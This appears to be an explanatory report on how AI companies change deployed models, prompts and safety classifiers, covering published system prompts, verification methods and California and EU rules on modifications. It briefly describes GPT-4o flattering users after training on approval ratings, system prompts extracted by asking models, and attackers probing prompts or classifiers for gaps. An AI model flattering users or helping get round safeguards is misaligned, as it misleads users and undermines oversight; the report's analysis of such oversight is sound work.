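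A shutdown is easier to notice than a redirect, though it looks harsher. If the shop's chatbot stops working, the shop would notice within minutes and know the cause. With a redirect, the chatbot keeps answering, perhaps with a wrong return policy, and no error message appears. A shutdown therefore suits a company that has to vouch for its answers, while a redirect does less harm to a hobbyist who has forgotten about an old program.

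### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT and comes back

People who use ChatGPT have much less control than developers who build on OpenAI's models. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected, some because they had grown attached to the older model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Developers kept access to it throughout.

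OpenAI later retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT after all. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* quotes the company's explanation that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI wanted them to adjust a newer model's warmth and tone through settings instead.

There was also a safety argument for removing GPT-4o. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* relays the view of one critic, Terre, that the model's training made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. He considered the campaign to save GPT-4o evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its removal. OpenAI's trouble with the April 2025 update supports the first point. The second is weaker, since people also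 campaign to keep products because they are useful.

### How much models change under one name

The best-known measurement of such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first edition, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers concluded that the model had become much less intelligent.

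Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in that test was prime, so a model unable to do the task would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "not prime". They found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". When Chen and colleagues then added numbers that were not prime, the drop between versions was smaller, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of it to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step.

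The paper also reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test counted those marks as errors, so the drop doesn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

This criticism is right about ability, but software that ran GPT-4's code directly would still have broken in June, however good the code inside the marks was. Customers need to know whether the new version works with the products they have built, and a general measure of ability cannot show that.

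Companies sometimes make large improvements to a model after release without changing its name, as OpenAI did in October 2025 when it updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. If customers had been able to refuse that update, those who did would have kept the worse answers.

### What a pinned version leaves open

Pinning a model keeps its weights the same, but a request passes through other software on its way to the model and back. A pinned version would not have protected anyone from Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 or from the overloaded Gemini safety filter in February 2026. The supplier can also make a safety classifier stricter, or add instructions of its own, without changing the model's name.

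CrowdStrike's customers were in the same position in 2024. An AI company could close much of this gap by giving the whole service a version number that covers the weights, classifiers, hidden instructions and serving software. Keeping many such combinations running would be hard, and a company would not want to leave an old classifier in place after someone found a way around it. A simpler remedy is to announce changes to these parts and let customers try them before they take effect.

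The shop can partly protect itself by running its tests every week, even though it has pinned the model. It should also keep its own prompts under version control. OpenAI used to store reusable prompts for developers, but it planned to end that service on November 30, 2026, and told them to move the text into their programs, where it can go through the same review as the rest of the code.

### The case for waiting and the case against

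A customer who delays new rules is exposed for longer to the attacks they would have stopped. Suppose a hospital expects a crash like the one in July 2024 once in ten years, at a cost of $2 million, or an average of $200,000 a year. If holding rules back for a day prevents the crash but raises the yearly chance of a $10 million break-in by one percentage point, the delay costs an average of $100,000 a year and is worthwhile. At three points, it costs $300,000 a year and is not worthwhile. The hospital will find the added chance of a break-in hard to estimate, and the answer may differ between an operating room and a mail server exposed to the internet.

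Staying on an old version has other drawbacks. Mount Holyoke College notes that CrowdStrike recommends staying within two versions of the newest sensor for its breach warranty to apply. A company that pins a model keeps its known faults as well as its familiar answers, and when the provider retires the model, the company has to adapt to all the changes at once.

Customers who can't choose when an update takes effect, though, are forced to take part in the supplier's tests. Somebody has to receive each update first, preferably a volunteer who has a spare machine or can tolerate a bad answer. CrowdStrike's early-access setting lets customers volunteer. Suppliers could encourage this with a discount, since customers who go first help protect the rest.

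A supplier still has good reason to override a customer's delay in some emergencies, such as a fast-spreading attack. The contract can define those emergencies and require the supplier to notify the customer whenever it overrides a delay. It should also specify whether "updates" include data, which Delta and CrowdStrike may now need a court to settle.

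## Published prompts and change logs: what outsiders can check

Customers who cannot refuse a change to an AI service may still want to know about it. Anthropic and xAI publish some of their chatbots' system prompts, and OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behavior and a log of updates. Outsiders have used a visible prompt to get at least one bad instruction removed. But none of these documents covers everything that shapes an answer, and outsiders cannot confirm that a published prompt is the one in use.

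### What each company publishes

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for Claude's website and phone apps in August 2024, as Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* reported. Each model now has its own page. Some pages have several dated entries because Anthropic changed the prompt but kept the model's name, as it did twice with Opus 4.

Anthropic's *System prompts* warns that its pages contain only one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic does not publish. Another edition lacks this warning, so its readers could easily have assumed they were seeing everything.

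| Company | What it publishes | Complete? | Dated? | Earlier versions? | Reasons for changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Core prompt for Claude's apps | No | Yes | Yes, back to July 2024 | Not for individual edits |
| xAI | Templates for Grok's prompts | No | Yes | Yes, with gaps | Occasionally |
| OpenAI | Model Spec and release notes, but not ChatGPT's prompt | No | Yes | Yes | In general terms |
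| Google | Announcements of new Gemini features, but not the chatbot's prompt | No | Yes | No prompts to compare | For features |
| Meta | No chatbot prompt | No | No | No | No |

The entries for Google and Meta are based partly on Willison (2026), who wrote in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the prompts of its public chatbots. He did not count xAI, whose prompt collection was online but had apparently not changed for months.

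Companies are often more open about their programming tools. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI have public source code, so anyone can read the prompts in it. The Codex instructions for GPT-5.5 forbid unnecessary talk of goblins and raccoons. xAI released the code of Grok Build in July 2026, after the scandal over uploaded files, but Willison notes that the company published it all in one batch, with no earlier versions to compare.

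### Comparing two versions of a prompt

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. The next day, Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared its prompt with Fable 5's. He used software that marks every added and removed word:

| Change from Fable 5 to 5.1 | What an outsider can infer | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
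| Adds a ban on reproducing song lyrics, even a chorus | Claude will refuse more of these requests | Whether a lawsuit by two music publishers, reported days earlier, was the reason |
| Adds a ban on drawing known characters | Claude will refuse these even if the user only describes them | How often it will refuse original characters by mistake |
| Adds an instruction to be brief | Answers will be shorter | Whether they will be worse |
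| Removes rules against encouraging users to keep talking | Anthropic no longer thinks this prompt needs them | Whether it trained the model to behave this way, moved the rules or abandoned them |
| Removes the rule on ending abusive chats | Claude may no longer end them | Whether the rule is now somewhere else |

Outsiders can test whether a model has received an added line. In one example in the new prompt, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude is supposed to recognize the video game character Sonic, refuse to draw him and offer a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison typed the same request and got the axolotl, which is good evidence that Fable 5.1 had received that passage.

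Researchers can also run a full regression test with either version of the prompt, because Anthropic does not apply these prompts when developers use its models directly. The new instruction to be brief is worth testing this way, since a limit on answer length seemed to make Claude Code worse in April.

Removed lines are harder to interpret. Breunig (2025) found that Claude 4's system prompt no longer included short fixes for well-known trick questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". Claude 4 answered that question correctly when he tried it, which suggests that Anthropic had used the prompt as a temporary fix until it could train a better model.

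Opus 4.7's prompt dropped an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly", and Willison presumed that the new model no longer overused them. But the same instruction appeared in Fable 5.1's prompt less than five months later, so this explanation may not fit every removal.

The rule on ending abusive chats had apparently just moved to a separate block of instructions that Anthropic does not publish. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the rule, the model described a detailed procedure and said it came from that block. The model could not have taken the procedure from the published prompt, which supports its account.

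Publishing a prompt can also reveal where an answer comes from. The Opus 5 prompt includes Anthropic's summary of the US export controls that interrupted access to two of its models in June 2026. Someone who asks Claude about the dispute can read the prompt and see that the answer starts from a summary written by Anthropic, one of the parties.

### What the published text leaves out

In April 2026 Willison asked Claude to list its tools, the actions it can take outside the conversation, and got a list of 23 names with descriptions. Anthropic's published prompt did not include the descriptions, although they help determine when the model searches the web or opens a file. According to Claude's reply, other unpublished parts of the prompt cover memory, past chats and citations.

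Developers may get hidden instructions too. In August 2025 Willison sent GPT-5 only the words "current date" through OpenAI's API. The model gave the correct date, which it could not have learned in training. When he added the system prompt "speak french", it gave the date in French, so his prompt had not replaced OpenAI's hidden text.

Another user extracted what appears to be more of that text, including a default answer length of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. If OpenAI changed the 3 to a 2, the online shop's chatbot might start leaving out details even though the shop had pinned the model and left its own prompt unchanged.

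Companies can also run experiments that outsiders can't see. TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users* reports that between November 1 and 14, 2025, xAI sent a growing share of users to early versions of a new model without telling them. Someone reading a published prompt would not have known which model was answering, or whether the company had changed a safety classifier.

### How well xAI has kept its collection

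The published history of Grok's prompt did not include the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025, so it misled people who were looking for the cause. Willison read the public prompt and guessed that the cause was an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI later named different lines, which he could not have seen.

xAI was much quicker a week later. When it corrected Grok 4's prompts on July 15, Willison could link to the new lines the same day. The history also recorded a small revision that xAI made afterwards. So xAI published a correction it wanted people to see within a day, but not the instructions that had caused the more serious failure.

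The updates then became rare. In late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page dated the last change to September 2. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*, from January 2026, found that xAI had last edited the safety rules two months earlier. At the end of May, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* listed the latest change as six months old and rated the project inactive.

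xAI still had the collection online in September 2026. It had promised to let the public comment on every prompt change, so either it did not change Grok's prompts for half a year or it stopped publishing the changes. The second is more likely, because xAI released newer models during that time. By April an unofficial collection already included a prompt extracted from Grok 4.2.

### Has publication led to faster repairs?

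The best evidence that seeing a system prompt helps outsiders catch problems comes from February 2025, when users got Grok to reveal an instruction about Musk and Trump. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Babuschkin as saying that xAI "immediately reverted" the instruction once people pointed it out. Users would probably have taken longer to notice the problem from Grok's answers alone.

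Publication did not prevent a worse problem in January 2026, when Grok caused a scandal by producing sexualized pictures of real people. Ars Technica found that the published safety rules prohibited sexual material involving children but also told Grok to "assume good intent" and not to treat the words "teenage" or "girl" as proof that someone was underage. Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk Is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* pointed to the same passage. The rules had been public for about two months, but xAI had not corrected them.

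The text later became evidence in court. Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, is suing xAI over fake sexual images of her. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that her lawyers rely on an instruction in the prompts that there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". GDN Online reports that the prompts also instructed Grok not to help users who were clearly trying to commit crimes.

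To prove that a particular line caused a particular picture, someone would have to run the system with and without that line, because the wording is not enough. xAI can run that test much more easily than Asato can.

### What the US government asks sellers to disclose

The US Office of Management and Budget sets rules for what federal agencies buy. On December 11, 2025, its director issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum telling agencies to require that the language models they buy be truthful and politically neutral. It implements an executive order against what President Trump calls "woke AI".

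Agencies must ask every seller for its acceptable use rules, a summary document about the model or system, user guides, and a way to report bad answers. They don't have to ask for system prompts, but may do so if they decide they need more information, especially about how the model should respond when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

It may also ask what the safety filters block and whether a reseller has added its own prompts or classifiers. The memorandum advises agencies not to demand model weights if they can avoid it.

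These disclosures go to the agency, not the public, and mostly describe the product at the time of purchase. According to a footnote, agencies should consider requiring an update when the seller adds new features or components. The footnote does not clearly cover a one-sentence change to a prompt, though a change of about that size may have been enough to make Grok bring up South Africa in unrelated replies.

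Lawfare, a website on law and national security, also criticizes the policy for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for being lenient on existing contracts, which agencies have to change only where practicable, at the latest before they extend them. But a seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) sent a letter on the new rules in May. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

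It bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or they are "readily accessible" to the user. The second exception may encourage openness, because a company with an opinionated system prompt could argue that publishing the prompt helps it comply.

### The case against publication

An attacker who has a prompt's exact text can look for gaps in it. Fable 5.1's prompt allows Claude to reproduce poems published before 1929, so a user might lie about a poem's date. Anthropic anticipated this and told Claude to rely on its own knowledge of the date.

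Keeping system prompts secret would not stop determined attackers. Trendshift tracks a popular collection, regularly updated by volunteers, of prompts extracted from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Secrecy mainly keeps the prompts from ordinary users. The case for secrecy is stronger for safety classifiers, because attackers who knew the exact rules and threshold could adjust a request until it passed. A company could publish a classifier's error rates instead.

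Prompts can also have commercial value. OpenAI built ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students instead of giving them answers, by writing instructions with teachers and other specialists. A competitor could copy those instructions. But Willison got what appears to be the full text by asking ChatGPT for it, and a prompt written for one model may work less well on another.

The objection that companies will write prompts for show is harder to answer. A company that knows journalists and lawyers will read its prompt has a reason to put awkward instructions in an unpublished block, or to train the model to behave that way without instructions. Asato's lawsuit strengthens that incentive. As long as companies choose what to publish, outsiders need some way to check it.

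### Stronger ways to check

Outsiders can already check part of what a company sends to its model if the program runs on their own computer. Willison got Claude Code's prompt in October 2025 by recording what the program sent to Anthropic. This is better evidence than asking a model for its prompt, but it misses any instructions the company adds on its servers.

A company could also publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the full prompt. Changing even a comma produces a completely different code, and there is no known practical way to write another text that produces the same code. The company can keep the prompt private, but if something goes wrong, it has to produce a text that matches the published code, so it cannot pass off an altered prompt as the original.

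A company can publish a hash, a short code calculated from a prompt's text, while keeping the prompt secret. It should mix a long random number into the calculation and reveal that number when it releases the text. Otherwise outsiders could discover a short secret instruction by hashing likely sentences until one matches. If the prompt consists of separate blocks, each block needs its own hash. Ten optional blocks can make 1,024 different prompts, but they need only ten hashes, plus one for the core.

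A commitment proves that the text existed on a given date, but not that the model received it. Some processors can sign a record of the program they are running. If that program rejects any instructions that lack a published commitment, the signed record would link the commitment to the live service. Somebody would still have to inspect the program, and users would have to trust the processor's maker.

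An independent auditor could check the service more directly by comparing the approved prompt with what the model received in a random sample of conversations. The company could remove the users' messages first. If 1% of conversations had different instructions, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. To detect an experiment on 0.1% of conversations equally reliably, the auditor would need a sample of about 3,000.

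Even a perfectly verified prompt does not tell customers how the answers have changed. For that, a company can keep a log of measured behavior. An entry for a ban on song lyrics might look like this, with invented figures from 1,000 attempts at each task:

| Task | Completed before | Completed after |
|---|---|---|
| Write out the chorus of a recent song | 31% | 1% |
| Explain what a recent song is about | 98% | 91% |
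| Write an original song for a birthday | 99% | 84% |

The first row shows that the ban works. The other two show side effects that nobody could have found by reading the prompt. The same tests would also detect a change in the weights, a classifier or a router, if the company ran them on the complete product.

xAI did something close to this for one release. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) states that the company tested the model with the system prompt it uses in the live product. Those results apply only until xAI edits the prompt, so a useful log would repeat the tests after every change. An outside group should write some of the questions and keep them secret, because a company could otherwise train its model to pass.

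## Should system prompts, classifiers and weights be governed as code?

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1 only to people and organizations Anthropic has vetted. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 passed risky requests in these fields to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

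Anthropic assumes that Fable 5.1 could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It still rates the risk of a resulting catastrophe as low, though not negligible, because of protections that include classifiers that check conversations as they happen, limits on who can get an exemption, and a rapid response to new ways around the classifiers. Switching off the classifiers would leave the model's weights unchanged but remove much of Anthropic's reason for calling the risk low.

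The system prompt also affects the risk. In Anthropic's standard tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It handled harmful requests better on Claude's website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. A company that tests new weights carefully but lets staff edit prompts and classifiers freely therefore leaves part of its protection unchecked.

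### What "as code" would require

Governing system prompts, classifiers and weights as code would require a version history that records who made each change and why, a second reviewer, automated tests that can block a release, staged rollout, rollback, and a named owner who remains responsible for the change after release.

| Requirement | System prompt | Classifier | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
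| Version history | Save each text | Save the classifier with its threshold and written rules | Save each set with a record of the training that produced it |
| Second reviewer | Can read the whole text | Can read the rules and threshold, but not what the classifier has learned | Can read only the training plan and test results |
| Automated tests | Compare answers under the old and new text | Count harmful requests missed and harmless ones stopped | Test many kinds of behavior, since any could change |
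| Staged rollout | Monitor the content of answers | Reveals false alarms but few misses | Monitor the content of answers |
| Rollback | Usually quick | Quick, but may reopen a hole | Slower: OpenAI took about 24 hours with GPT-4o |
| Named owner | Answers for the final text, including other teams' lines | Answers for both kinds of mistake | Answers for the combined effect of all training changes |

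Prompts need both review and testing, because each can catch harms that the other misses. Review works well when the harm is in the prompt's meaning. Anyone who read Grok's February 2025 instruction to ignore certain sources about Musk and Trump could have objected at once. Many tests would have missed it because the answers it produced looked normal. But no reviewer could have told from the wording that a 25-word limit would make Claude Code worse at programming.

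A staged rollout can mislead engineers about a classifier. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and engineers loosen a classifier so that it catches 60% of harmful messages instead of 80%. The change also reduces the harmless messages it stops from 1,000 in a million to 100. In a canary group that sends 50,000 messages, the classifier would catch about three harmful messages instead of four, which nobody would notice. It would stop about five harmless messages instead of 50, which would look like a success. The company has to measure misses on a prepared set of harmful requests before the rollout.

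A reviewer of weights has to look at the training plan instead. Before OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a reviewer could have asked, without understanding the weights, what the model would learn from a reward for thumbs-up ratings. Only tests could have shown how much the model would flatter users.

### The case for equal treatment

Companies can often change an AI system's behavior in several ways that look much the same to the customer. If the online shop wants its chatbot to stop giving medical advice about vitamins, an engineer could add a sentence to the prompt, install a classifier that blocks health questions, or retrain the model on examples of polite refusals.

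If the shop requires two weeks of tests for new weights, a day for a classifier and nothing for a prompt, a busy engineer will change the prompt even if that works worst. Unequal rules affect how engineers build the product as well as how carefully they check it. They also leave the records of recent changes in different places, and engineers need those records when the chatbot starts giving bad answers.

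### The objections

Some of these changes are urgent. If someone publishes a way to get weapon-making instructions from a chatbot on a Friday evening, the company should not wait until Monday for a full set of tests. But this justifies rushing only changes that block more requests, not changes that let more through.

Urgent blocking can also do harm. Gemini's overloaded safety filter cut off business customers in February 2026, and a classifier that blocks too much could keep a model from answering someone in danger. Testing a new rule on a few hundred ordinary requests takes minutes, so there is time to do it even for an emergency change.

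Review can also become a formality. Cloudflare's firewall team received about eight change requests a day in 2019. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, that adds up to 2 hours and 40 minutes a day. A colleague with other work will soon start approving changes after a glance, and everyone else may check less carefully because somebody has approved them. This is a good reason not to give every edit the same review, but it doesn't justify skipping review of the few that could do serious harm.

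Review doesn't guarantee safety either. Claude Code's caching bug passed both human and automated reviews. But several imperfect checks can be useful together. If review catches 40% of bad changes, tests catch 60% and a canary catches 70%, only about 7% get past all three (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3).

That calculation assumes the checks miss different faults. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o did not meet that condition because it relied on user approval, as the model's training had. A company therefore gains more from adding a different kind of check than from repeating one it already has.

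### Checks that depend on what a change could do

One compromise is to base the checks on a change's possible effect instead of its file type. Correcting a typo in the shop's greeting might need only an automatic test. Letting the chatbot issue refunds would have to meet all six requirements, even if it took only one line in the prompt.

Somebody then has to judge the possible effect in advance, which is hard. Cloudflare's engineers thought the switch that caused the December 2025 outage was harmless. Factual questions are safer than a general guess about risk:

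- Will the change reach all users at once?
- Does it remove or loosen a safeguard?
- Does it give the model a new tool or new data?
- Would it take more than a few minutes to undo?

A "yes" to any of these would put the change through the full process. Cloudflare's switch would have qualified on the first question alone.

Some effects of a change appear in another company's product. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where one program rates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that rating to set how easily its ward alarms go off. If the first program's maker recalibrates it, even to make it more accurate, the alarms may become less reliable although nobody has changed the alarm program. A questionnaire for the first maker would not reveal this unless it included a question about who else uses the ratings.

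An emergency route lets one engineer make a change immediately and have it reviewed afterwards. Cloudflare's 2019 procedure let a non-urgent change use the fast route, so a company needs to restrict who can use such a route and for which changes. It could limit the route to blocking more requests or restoring an approved version, and require a second person to confirm the change within a day. It should also count how often the route is used, because if a third of all changes are emergencies, engineers are probably using it to avoid the normal checks.

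A company can also approve a range of changes in advance, as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans. It might let staff set a classifier's threshold anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, provided the classifier still catches at least 950 of 1,000 harmful test requests. The company can then discuss the limits carefully before a change is urgent. It has to keep adding new requests to the test because attackers change their methods, and a classifier could stay within the limits while becoming less useful.

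### What counts as a modification in law

The rules in California and the European Union address how much a product must change before somebody has to assess it or report on it again. They do not tell AI companies to handle prompts as code.

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company that alters another company's model takes on a model maker's duties. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI, makers of the most advanced models agree to write a risk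 report on each model and keep it up to date.

| Rule | Prompt edit | Classifier change | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: new public report | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if the modification is substantial |
| AI Act: new assessment of a high-risk system | If unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Same test | Same test |
| Commission guidelines: duties of a model maker | No | No | Normally only if another company uses more than a third of the original computing power |
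| EU code: updated risk report | Rarely | If it seriously weakens the case that the risk is acceptable | If it seriously weakens that case |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, which include incidents that harm more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer decides for itself when a modified model needs a new report, but its published safety framework must explain how it decides.

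The phrase refers to a version of the model, and editing a prompt or changing a separate classifier does not change the model. A company could therefore remove Fable 5.1's biology classifier without clearly triggering a new report. It might still have to revise its framework if the framework relied on that classifier. National Law Review notes that developers must publish material changes to the framework, and the reasons for them, within 30 days. The public could learn of the change a month after it took effect.

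An older California law is worded more broadly and applies to a substantial modification of a generative AI "system or service", which could include a new prompt. But it requires only documentation about training data, which a prompt edit doesn't change.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act comes closest to judging changes by their effect. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider carries out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. A later change is a substantial modification, and requires a new assessment, if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

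Schnurr describes a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. Its personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. This could change who gets an interview, although nobody has altered any code or training data. Schnurr thinks the law is unclear on whether such a change is substantial.

He suggests that regulators publish a list of changes that may affect compliance. His own list includes system prompts that unlock new abilities, replaced input or output filters, and new safety thresholds. He makes these recommendations in a paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on the subject when he wrote in June 2026.

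The exemption for planned changes lets an assessor approve changes in advance, but it also gives providers a reason to describe them as broadly as possible. An assessor who accepts "routine improvements to the prompt" has approved almost any change to it. A useful plan would list the tests each new prompt has to pass.

This test mostly does not apply to general chatbots. Their makers do not offer them for a particular high-risk purpose, so they have no conformity assessment to compare a change with. The edit that made Grok bring up South Africa would probably have fallen outside the test. The rules on high-risk systems also do not apply until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

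The Act may even discourage staged rollouts. It exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, and Schnurr finds it unclear how this applies to trials on randomly chosen users. If giving an update to 5% of users counted as releasing it, a company would have to finish its compliance work before it could learn anything from those users. The Act provides a separate legal route for real-world tests of high-risk systems, but Schnurr sees no equivalent for general-purpose models.

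### The compute threshold

The European Commission's guidelines measure a modification by the computing power it uses. If one company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, another company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than 10²⁵ operations to modify it. If the online shop retrains the model on its old customer emails using 10²⁰ operations, it uses only 1/100,000 of that threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most such retraining falls below the threshold.

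A prompt edit uses no training computation, and training a separate classifier does not modify the model. The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the amount of training better than the danger, since a little training can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. The Commission calls the threshold "indicative", and the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission could therefore treat a small but dangerous modification as an exception.

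The law firm Orrick points out in its *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that the threshold never applies to the original maker. The Commission considers a model to begin with its large pre-training run, the first long stage of training on huge amounts of data, and to include everything its maker does to it afterwards. By that reasoning, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model under two names, and GPT-4o remains the same model after its maker retrains it.

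Makers who change a model's weights must still keep its documentation up to date, and makers of models with systemic risk must continuously assess and reduce that risk. But because a new set of weights does not count as a new model, the guidelines set no clear point at which the maker has to start again.

### The EU code of practice

The code of practice sets such a moment for models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must update its risk report if it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. If the company caused this by deliberately changing the model, it must complete the new risk assessment before releasing the change. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code* likewise says that a full risk assessment comes before each update of the report.

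Removing Fable 5.1's biology classifier should therefore trigger an update, because Anthropic's case depends partly on it, though a small adjustment to the classifier might not. Most prompt edits, even harmful ones, would not trigger an update, since a chatbot can insult or flatter people without creating a systemic risk.

Some prompt edits could still make the report inaccurate. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that the report must describe the principles a model should follow and the subjects it should refuse, where these could significantly affect systemic risk. If a company deleted a rule about refusing weapons requests from its prompt, that description could immediately become wrong.

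The Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, it has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when cooperation fails. Regulators and companies may therefore decide in private what counts as a serious change.

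### When Anthropic tests again

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and, at regular intervals, a risk report covering all its models. Changes to safeguards do not trigger either document, so a change can take effect before either one covers it. When the company loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, its latest risk report covered only the period up to July 15. Anthropic did test the new classifier and publish an account of it.

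Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and the EU code. SB 53 requires the company to explain in that framework when a modified model needs new disclosures.

Even for new models, Anthropic decides how much to test. If a model does not advance the frontier, Anthropic may skip expensive work, such as trials that measure how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks. When testers assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could help with weapons, they generally used an earlier version trained not to refuse. This is sensible, because testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses to answer. But the results apply to the released model only if the two versions have similar abilities, which Anthropic believes they do.

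The safeguard settings used in the tests are less clear. In one part of the system card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards, and in another as having none. A safeguard version number beside each result would remove the ambiguity and show readers when a later change had made the result out of date.
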